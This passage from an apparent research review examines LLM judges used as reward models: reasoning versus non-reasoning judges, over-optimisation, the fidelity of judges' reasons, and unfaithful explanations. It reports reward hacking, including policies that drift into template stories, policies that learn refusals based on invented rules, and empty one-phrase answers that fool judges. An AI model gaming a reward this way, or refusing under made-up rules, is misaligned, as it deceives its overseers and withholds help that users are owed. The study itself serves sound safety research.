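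The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the training judge picked the better of each pair. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the team saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of test prompts, giving about 47 snapshots per run.

The gold judge compared stories from different snapshots, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one competitor beats the other:

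P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 126 points means winning about 67% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. Only gaps within one set of ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,500 from the training judge doesn't indicate the same quality as a rating of 1,500 from the gold judge.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than the non-reasoning judge did. But the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge usually reached a higher best gold rating. The table shows how much higher, and its last column converts that gap into the share of comparisons that the non-reasoning judge's policy should win.

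| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
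| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Policies peaked higher with the non-reasoning judge in seven of the eight settings. The average gap was 126 points, and the interval for the gap lay entirely above zero in five settings. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked at 1048 with the reasoning judge and 1013 with the non-reasoning one. Because a peak may be a lucky snapshot, the team also averaged the five best snapshots of each run. The non-reasoning judge still led in the same seven settings, and the average gap was 107 points.

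These intervals understate the uncertainty. Raychev and colleagues calculated them by resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs of the judges and policies. Each setting has only one run per kind of judge. Four of the eight settings also use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so if the reasoning judge happened to turn out badly, it would affect half the table's results.

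Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peak gold ratings, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 points for policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size shows over-optimisation especially clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the training judge would prefer the final stories to those from step 320 about 72% of the time, but the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time.

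Some of the variation is noise. In another run, the gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps, about as much as the average gap between the two kinds of judge. A fall of 302 points is harder to attribute to noise, although this policy's rating was still 577 ten steps before the end.

Another test compared versions of a single reasoning judge, saved at different points in its training. The judge's agreement with the gold judge was 59.7% before training, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. Yet the 250-step version trained better policies than the 300-step version. Both versions reasoned and came from the same training run, so reasoning and training method can't explain the difference. The last 50 steps seem to have made the judge better at comparing Reddit stories but worse at comparing the policy's. However, this is a single comparison with shorter policy runs (40,000 prompts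 instead of 90,000), so the result could be due to chance.

### Larger judges, larger policies and a looser limit

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With non-reasoning judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1488 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. Reasoning judges improved less regularly with size, as the policy peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion judge and 1451 with the 14-billion one.

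Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best ratings. For non-reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The formula has six coefficients but was fitted to only 16 runs, so it describes these runs well but may not predict others.

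The better way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge also depended on whether the judge reasoned. With non-reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored higher than the reverse, 1645 to 1513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge scored higher, 1488 to 1402. Equal parameter counts don't mean equal compute, because a judge that writes out its reasoning uses far more compute per verdict than one that doesn't.

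A judge might help because it is much larger than the policy or because it is good at judging. Wang's experiment with maths answers offers some evidence on which matters more. It paired a policy of 0.5 billion parameters with a judge about six times its size, and a policy of 1.5 billion parameters with a judge about five times its size. If relative size mattered most, the first judge should have stayed reliable for longer. But it took only about 17 steps to start accepting 30% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected, while the second judge, which was larger and more accurate, took about 45. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, although Wang tested too few combinations of policy and judge to settle the question statistically.

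Larger policies seemed to over-optimise against the reasoning judge sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion one at around step 130. The non-reasoning judge's advantage also grew with policy size, from −35 points with the smallest policy to 113, 135 and then 302 with the larger ones. A more capable policy may find the reasoning judge's flaws sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't test this directly. Gao and colleagues' larger policy did not over-optimise sooner than their smaller one, and Wang found no consistent effect of policy size.

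The team also varied the DPO coefficient, β, which controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. For each pair of stories, the loss has the same form as the one for scalar reward models:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The margin measures, in log-probability, how much more the policy favours the preferred story over the rejected one than the starting model did. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, a margin of 30 cuts the loss to 0.05, so there is little left to gain from that pair. If β is 0.002, the same margin only cuts the loss to 0.66, so training keeps pushing the policy further.

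With a non-reasoning judge, looser limits gave better results. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested, though not every reduction in β raised it. The limit may still be useful, because these runs covered only about 260 steps and a tightly limited policy may not have moved far enough to collect the available gains. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early.

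The main comparison used β = 0.02, and its six highest-rated combinations of policy and judge all peaked between steps 420 and 460, just before the ratings end. Four of the six used non-reasoning judges. Their policies might have started to decline soon afterwards, as policies did in Liu and colleagues' longer runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that non-reasoning judges did well for 460 steps than that they resist over-optimisation in general.

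### Would readers prefer these stories?

No person compared the finished policies' stories, but Raychev and colleagues checked some of them with a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which also gave its verdicts without reasoning. In two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy, it compared stories from the snapshots that the gold judge had rated highest, using 40 prompts per setting. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The total was 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%.

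The team calls this check inconclusive, and it doesn't show which policy wrote better stories, but it does suggest that the gold judge's preference was unusually strong. The gold ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins out of 80. The other judge gave only 42, and even the top of its interval is well below 75%. Some drop is normal because the team had picked each policy's best moment by the gold judge's own ratings. The other judge also applied different criteria, including originality and coherence.

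The stories had become repetitive. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot trained with the non-reasoning judge began with the same line. These stories also repeated more lines than the corresponding ones from the policy trained with the reasoning judge, although both sets had drifted towards a template. A reader would notice the shared opening after a few stories, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect that the same opening appears under hundreds of other prompts.

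Even before a policy starts exploiting it, a judge trained on upvotes is only a modest guide to what people like in model-written fiction. Fein and colleagues trained a scalar judge on LitBench, had it rank 64 model-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed people the stories it ranked highest and lowest. People chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. On human-written pairs, the same kind of judge had agreed with the upvotes 78% of the time. Upvotes are also biased, because people vote partly for social reasons and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

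Both experiments measured success by a gold judge whose scores may not reflect quality. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge gave top marks to refusals based on invented rules. In the second, the gold judge gave its highest ratings to stories that nearly all began the same way.

### What differed between the two experiments

The table sets out the main differences.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
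|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on upvotes, verdict at once |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitated the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then GRPO | GRPO on the gold judge's verdicts only |
| Training of non-reasoning judges | Imitated the gold judge's scores | Imitated the gold judge's verdicts |
| Form of judgement | Score from 0 to 9; pairwise in a follow-up | Pairwise |
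| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps, usually no KL penalty | Online DPO, about 460 steps, β = 0.02 |
| Measure | Gold judge's score; win rate in the follow-up | Elo from the gold judge's comparisons |
| Better under the gold judge | Reasoning judges | Non-reasoning judges in seven of eight settings |

The form of judgement alone can't explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues found the same advantage for reasoning when their judges compared pairs. Wang and colleagues showed that a good pairwise judge can give a poor reward if developers convert its verdicts into numbers badly, but Raychev and colleagues avoided this problem by using the verdicts directly in online DPO.

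The task could matter more, since Fein and colleagues had already found that reasoning made judges worse at comparing stories. But their reasoning judges were less accurate on the fixed test, whereas Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate and fell behind only when used to train policies. If reasoning is a handicap in judging fiction, the handicap must appear mainly on the policy's own stories.

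The difference in training length may also have contributed. The policies trained against Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges began their steep climb after 700 to 1,000 steps, and Raychev and colleagues' ratings end before then. Neither team varied only the task or only the policy's training algorithm, so their results can't rule out either as a cause.

### Two possible explanations

The explanations below are inferences from comparing the two studies. Neither team tested them against each other.

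One possibility is that reasoning judges do badly when they learn only from verdicts. Liu and colleagues trained some of their reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, and policies hacked them. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' main comparison also learned only from verdicts. If this is the cause, the two studies agree about these judges, and only Liu and colleagues trained policies against the kind that did well, which had learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

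Verdict-only training may have this effect because its reward ignores the quality of the reasoning. A judge could learn to look for features that happen to separate good Reddit stories from bad ones but might mean little in stories from a policy trained to score well with that judge. Raychev and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. Results from the saved versions of their reasoning judge also fit this explanation, since the last stretch of training on verdicts made the judge more accurate but led to worse policies.

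But this explains only part of the result. Liu and colleagues' verdict-only reasoning judges did about as badly as their non-reasoning judges. If the same had happened with stories, the two kinds of judge would have roughly tied, but the non-reasoning judges were clearly ahead.

The other possibility is that a judge does better when it works in the same way as the gold judge. That was the pattern in both experiments: the gold judge reasoned in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where reasoning judges did better, but not in Raychev and colleagues', where non-reasoning judges did. Blind spots shared with the gold judge may have made Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges look better than they were, and could have done the same for Raychev and colleagues' non-reasoning judges.

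Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this idea. When stories become very different from the training data, a fine-tuned judge may revert to the preferences of the model it started from. The gold judge and the non-reasoning judges all started from Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning, so they might revert to similar preferences. The reasoning judges also started from Qwen3, but their written reasoning could lead them to different preferences.

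Working in the same mode as the gold judge clearly isn't enough, though. Liu and colleagues' verdict-only judges reasoned, as their gold judge did, and still failed. Raychev and colleagues also trained policies against two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges that had no training as judges. The reasoning one produced the higher peak gold rating, 542 to 476, even though the gold judge doesn't reason. A 66-point gap between single runs is weak evidence, but it counts against an explanation based on mode alone. After the two were trained as judges, the non-reasoning one led by 961 to 803.

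A narrower explanation fits better. In both experiments, the judges that did best had learned to imitate everything the gold judge wrote. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge writes only a verdict, so their non-reasoning judges imitated its whole output. Liu and colleagues' gold judge writes reasoning and then a score, and only their distilled judges imitated both.

This would also explain several of the smaller results. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges imitated the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning, and policies hacked them even when they had rubrics from the gold judge. Judges that imitated the gold judge's shorter, low-effort reasoning did worse than those that imitated its full reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' check, most of the non-reasoning judges' advantage disappeared when the evaluator was a different Qwen3 model from the one they had imitated, even though it also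 answered directly.

This explanation was built to fit results that were already known, so it needs to be tested on new ones. It also doesn't show whether a judge learns better standards by imitating the gold judge or just picks up its mistakes.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would cross the kind of gold judge with the kind of training judge. Researchers could take one strong model and train it on the same human preferences in two ways, so that one gold judge reasons and the other answers at once. The training judges would then include:

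- non-reasoning judges that imitate a gold judge's verdicts
- non-reasoning judges trained on those verdicts with GRPO
- reasoning judges trained on those verdicts with GRPO
- reasoning judges that first imitate the reasoning gold judge's reasoning

Neither study includes the second kind, so nobody can tell how much of Raychev and colleagues' result comes from reasoning and how much from using GRPO instead of imitation.

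The researchers would train the same policy against each judge, with the same prompts and algorithm, and have every resulting policy scored by both gold judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't. If the problem is learning only from verdicts, policies trained against reasoning judges that learned that way should score badly with both gold judges, while policies trained against judges that learned from good reasoning should score well with both. If similarity to the gold judge matters more, each gold judge should give higher scores to policies trained against judges of its own type. People would also need to read some of the answers, since a policy could get high scores from both gold judges with bad answers.

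Another test would take less compute because it wouldn't require training any policies. Raychev and colleagues could have a reasoning judge, trained on the same upvotes, compare the stories they have already saved. Liu and colleagues could have a non-reasoning judge score their policies' answers. If either ranking reversed, the choice of gold judge would explain much of the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues also propose comparing their gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training. Growing agreement between the two would support the idea that fine-tuned judges fall back on their old preferences.

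The team also ran one side experiment with a reasoning evaluator. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on general requests against Qwen3 judges of various sizes, with and without reasoning, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model evaluated the results. But the Qwen3 judges hadn't been trained to judge, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge learns from a gold judge of the same or the opposite kind. The team couldn't recover the exact numbers behind the plot and doesn't treat the experiment as a replication.

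As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either study or an experiment that crosses the two kinds of judge in this way. Wang's experiment is the closest in design because it pairs policies of different sizes with a range of judges, but none of those judges reasons before giving a verdict.

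## Does it matter whether the judge's reasons are right?

A judge that compares two answers can pick the better one for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user writes that a presentation went terribly because they froze in front of everyone. One answer sympathises, tells the user not to be too hard on themselves and lists three ways to recover. The other explains that fear of public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the bullet points make the answer easier to scan.

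On a fixed test, a judge that picks the more sympathetic answer is marked correct even if it chose that answer for its bullet points. In training, this can do harm because the policy keeps writing new answers, and some may have bullet points but no sympathy. If bullet points decide the verdict, a cold answer that has them would beat a kind answer that doesn't. The policy can learn to add bullet points without seeing the judge's explanation, because training makes winning answers more likely and adding bullet points is easier than working out what an upset person needs to hear.

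Training a judge on verdicts alone does little to prevent this, because bad reasons still earn the full reward whenever the verdict is right. That will happen often when the reasons rely on a feature that tends to accompany quality, such as neat formatting.

### Two judges with the same test scores

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that reason before giving a verdict: RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each judge, with a reward of 1 when the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise.

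The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, code, instruction following and conversation, but the average score of the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed. The judges' accuracy did not predict this collapse, as the table shows (all figures are percentages).

| Test set | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B wrong reasons | Qwen3-14B wrong reasons |
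|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons. To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the dataset's comments from human reviewers into one explanation. For the other two sets, the team told Gemini which answer was better and asked it to explain why. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in each explanation and checked whether the judge had named them. A vague remark, such as that one answer was "more detailed", didn't count.

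The team combines accuracy and reasons in a fidelity score:

fidelity score = correct verdicts with the right reasons / all verdicts = accuracy × (1 − wrong-reason rate)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%, for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.60, or 44.5%, for Qwen3-14B.

### How much depends on one judge

The team also trained policies against five other judges and compared each judge's test results with the average score of the policy trained against it. Across the three test sets, the judges' fidelity scores correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, while their accuracy correlated with it at only 0.22 to 0.38.

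The contrast is large, but it comes from only seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for much of it. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor on every test set, but accuracy no longer looks like a very weak one.

RRM-32B's bad reasons may have caused the collapse, but this comparison can't rule out a poor match between judge and policy. The other six judges are Qwen3 models, like the policy, while RRM-32B started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such mismatches led to poor results in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

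### Rewarding the reasons too

A better test is to train the same judge in two ways. Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, using the same pairs both times. One version earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other, trained with their R-Align method, earned it only when its reasons also matched the reference. Gemini was too expensive to grade the reasons throughout training, so they used gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and the average score of the policy trained against each.

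| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong-reason rate | Fidelity score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues at Meta that reasoning judges did well only when they learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The effect on reasons was less consistent in an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose wrong-reason rate fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two sets. Rewarding reasons helped at that size too, raising the policy's average from 57.6 to 59.7.

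Five of the eight benchmarks in the averages have answers that can be checked without a judge's opinion. They are two sets of competition maths problems and one test each of science, coding and following precise instructions. On those five, the policy averaged 57.8 before training, 55.8 after training against the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 57.0 after training against the R-Align judge. All of the R-Align policy's improvement over its starting point therefore came from the other three benchmarks, where language models mark conversational answers. One of those three is Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues' policies gamed.

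R-Align's advantage over verdict-only training is more believable because about a third of it comes from the checkable tests, or about half with the smaller judges. On those tests, though, the advantage was mostly that scores fell less during training.

### Checking reasons point by point

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a finer measure called rationale consistency, which is the average share of human reviewers' points that a judge also finds. The team took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and used GPT-5 to split the reviewers' comments into separate points, about four per pair. The judge lists five reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then matches those reasons to the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a judge can't get credit for several points with one broad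 remark.

For one pair of answers, the user had asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, including the idea of playing in advance. The reviewers noted that answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that answer B left out "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly picked B, but o3's explanation included three of these four points and o3-mini's included none. o3-mini instead praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could learn to claim that it had kept to a limit when it hadn't.

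Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Some of that shortfall may not be error, since a judge can give a good reason that no reviewer wrote down.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on the product of two scores:

reward = verdict score × rationale score

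The verdict score is 1 or 0. The rationale score is average precision, which gives more credit for good reasons near the top of the list. Suppose the reviewers made three points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Adding these and dividing by the reviewers' three points gives (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. If the matches came third and fourth, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or 0.28. A wrong verdict makes the reward zero, however good the reasons are. The verdict score is necessary because judges rewarded only for their reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

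The table compares scores, in percent, for this reward and verdict-only training on two tests. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench consists of hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
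| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Verdict-only training again made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On a separate set of creative writing, rewarding reasons mainly prevented a decline. Consistency there was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after verdict-only training and 0.25 with the combined reward.

The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% before training to 62% after verdict-only training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. They also found more vague criticism, such as a claim that some code had "a logical error" without saying where.

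They trained one policy against each version of the larger judge for 90 steps and tested both on Arena-Hard, where a language model again marked the answers. With the combined reward, the score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. The training was probably too short for the policies to develop a strategy as extreme as the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' much longer runs, so the experiment can't show whether better reasons delay over-optimisation.

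### A second team's results

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried the Qwen team's method on other models and found no benefit over verdict-only training. On seven benchmarks, judges based on Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9% with either method. Judges based on Gemma3-12B averaged 66.6% when training rewarded their reasons and 67.4% when it did not. Policies trained against the two Gemma judges for 100 steps were also about equally good.

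The comparison was uneven, however, because the method needs human comments and only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had them, while the verdict-only judges were trained on all 60,000. Nearly matching those judges with a fifth of the data is a respectable result. But a developer with comments on only a small part of the data would have little reason to use the method if it meant discarding the rest.

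Li and colleagues propose a way round this. They train a second model on the human comments to list the points that a good explanation should cover, and it can then list them for pairs without comments. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus that depends on how many of the points it covers correctly.

The policy trained against the resulting judge did better than the others on all three tests. The most informative is IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as length limits, so an answer can't raise the score by being persuasive. The policy started at 84.8% and fell to 83.7% after training against the verdict-only judge, but rose to 87.1% with the new judge. The gap between the two trained policies is only 18 of 541 prompts. Better reasons may not explain the whole gain, because the method also gives the judge another attempt,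 with hints, when all its first attempts at a pair fail.

### Who decides which reasons are right?

In each of these studies, a language model marks the judge's reasons, so the marking model's mistakes affect the result. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for *R-Align* and then compared judges' reasons with them. Gemini also had the lowest wrong-reason rate of any model on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, followed by GPT-5's thinking mode at 11.7%. Part of that lead may come from Gemini's reasons resembling the explanations it had written.

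Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's marking against people's on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. The two agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect), but this is a small sample from one judge. *C2-Faith* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that language models consistently overestimated how complete a chain of reasoning was after researchers had deleted steps from it. Wang and colleagues found that two different models gave almost identical rationale scores, so the scores are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could still be making the same mistake.

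Agreement with a reference isn't quite the same as being right, either. A judge may have a good reason that the reference lacks, or repeat the reference's points without showing that they support the verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score reasons without a reference explanation. They split each explanation into separate claims and ask whether the claims are true and follow from one another (soundness), whether they cover the important differences between the answers (coverage), and whether they are enough to justify the verdict (support). The overall score is

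quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

so an explanation that fails badly on one count can't make up for it on the others.

Sun and colleagues used this score to choose training examples for a Qwen3-8B judge. Compared with choosing by verdict alone, this raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders. One of their judges also gave reasons closer to the points human reviewers made, although it had not been trained on any such points. That makes it less likely that the judges had only learned to write reasons that score well. The scoring still relies on language models to identify the important differences, and the team did not train any policies using its judges as the reward.

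More thinking before the explanation usually improves the reasons. In Lai and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer3, turning on a thinking mode cut the wrong-reason rate from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Qwen3-4B model made for thinking had a rate of 34.9%, compared with 44.8% for its ordinary counterpart. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose with thinking on all three test sets, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3. All the models explained their verdicts in both modes, so these figures show the effect of extra thinking, not of giving reasons.

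Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b had a high rate, at 37.9%. It was the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the reasoning that their best judges imitated may often have been wrong. R-Align also used it during training to check reasons against a reference, though that is easier than producing them.

### Do the written reasons decide the verdict?

A judge's explanation can be sensible and still have little to do with its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by adding false labels to pairs of answers, such as dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. The team then swapped the labels and checked whether the verdict changed and whether the explanation mentioned the dates.

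On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. On stories, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but in very few or none on stories.

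The required output listed the verdict before the reason, so these explanations could not have affected it. The results show that a developer can't rely on such explanations to reveal a bias. The results are weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

But a judge that reasons first may not base its verdict on that reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer could often be predicted from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that state towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it, or gave true facts that didn't support it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that models often settled on an answer early and wrote much of their reasoning afterwards. Both papers studied models answering questions, so judges may behave differently.

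In *Opening LLM Judges*, the closest work on judges' internal states, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) changed the verdicts of 41 judges by editing activity partway through the network. They point out that editing information in a judge can change its verdict even if the judge doesn't normally use that information to reach one. They didn't study written reasoning, but the same caution applies to it.

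Writing reasons affects some judges' verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Qwen3-30B scored 52% worse on the benchmark's measures of consistency for hard comparisons when it did not write reasons. This shows that writing an explanation helped the judge, but not that the reasons it gave were the ones that mattered.

Developers can also tie a judge's scores more closely to its reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The judges couldn't change these notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone. Misleading labels then affected the verdicts and explanations much less. The test covered only summaries, and a label could still influence what a judge writes in its notes.

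Sun and colleagues edited answers to change an important strength or flaw, then checked whether the judge's assessment of that point changed too. Their Llama judge updated its assessment 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. It also became less likely to repeat a claim that was no longer true. Its reasons therefore followed the answers more closely, though the team notes that this doesn't show how the judge actually reaches its decisions.

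The distinction matters because a policy adapts to whatever affects the verdict, whether or not the judge mentions it. If training improved only the explanations, a policy could exploit the judge as easily as before. The better results on IFEval and R-Align's checkable tests are some evidence that the verdicts improved too. A more direct test would have a judge choose between a kind paragraph and a cold list of bullet points. RM-Bench comes close because it includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive format. The Qwen team's judges improved on it by two to three points.

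## Which of a judge's flaws does a policy find?

A policy can exploit only the flaws it comes across in training, so a list of a judge's flaws doesn't show which ones matter. This is easiest to study on questions with known answers, where the judge only checks whether the policy's answer matches a reference. Even on this simple task, some judges give full marks to answers with no content.

### Empty answers

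*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy got its rewards from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which received the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies consisted only of one short phrase announcing a thought process. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

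The team then tried ten empty answers on other judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases in various languages. The table gives the percentage of these that each judge accepted, averaged over five sets of questions. The last column gives the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6 | 95.1 |
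| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These judges had to reply with only yes or no, but o1 reasons before it replies. It had the lowest average in the table, though it was only slightly below GPT-4o on grade-school maths (17.6% against 21.5%). The judges are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of o1's lower average.

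A closer test asked four judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Averaged over the same five sets, the results were:

| Judge | Verdict at once | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6 | 40.4 |

With reasoning and voting, three judges improved, but the smallest Qwen judge's error rate tripled. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these techniques are unreliable. The comparison changed both at once, but voting mostly makes verdicts more consistent, so it probably didn't cause the increase.

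Reasoning did the most harm on grade-school maths, where it raised the share of empty answers that judge accepted from 12.8% to 87.6%. One possible reason is that the judge solves the problem, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the policy's answer without checking it. Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw Claude 4 do this and suspect that other large models do it too. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Solving the problem first had helped the judge in Zhou's experiment, but that judge had to compare its solution with the policy's answer.

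Training for the task removed most of the weakness. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 12.6% of the empty answers, while a version trained on 160,000 verdicts accepted 1.1%. Those verdicts came from the 72-billion-parameter model, which accepts two-thirds of empty answers. The smaller judge didn't pick up this flaw, presumably because the training answers were mostly real attempts. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions to the training data, labelled as wrong. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers and agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers as often as before. They don't report training a policy against this judge.

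### A better test score and a worse policy

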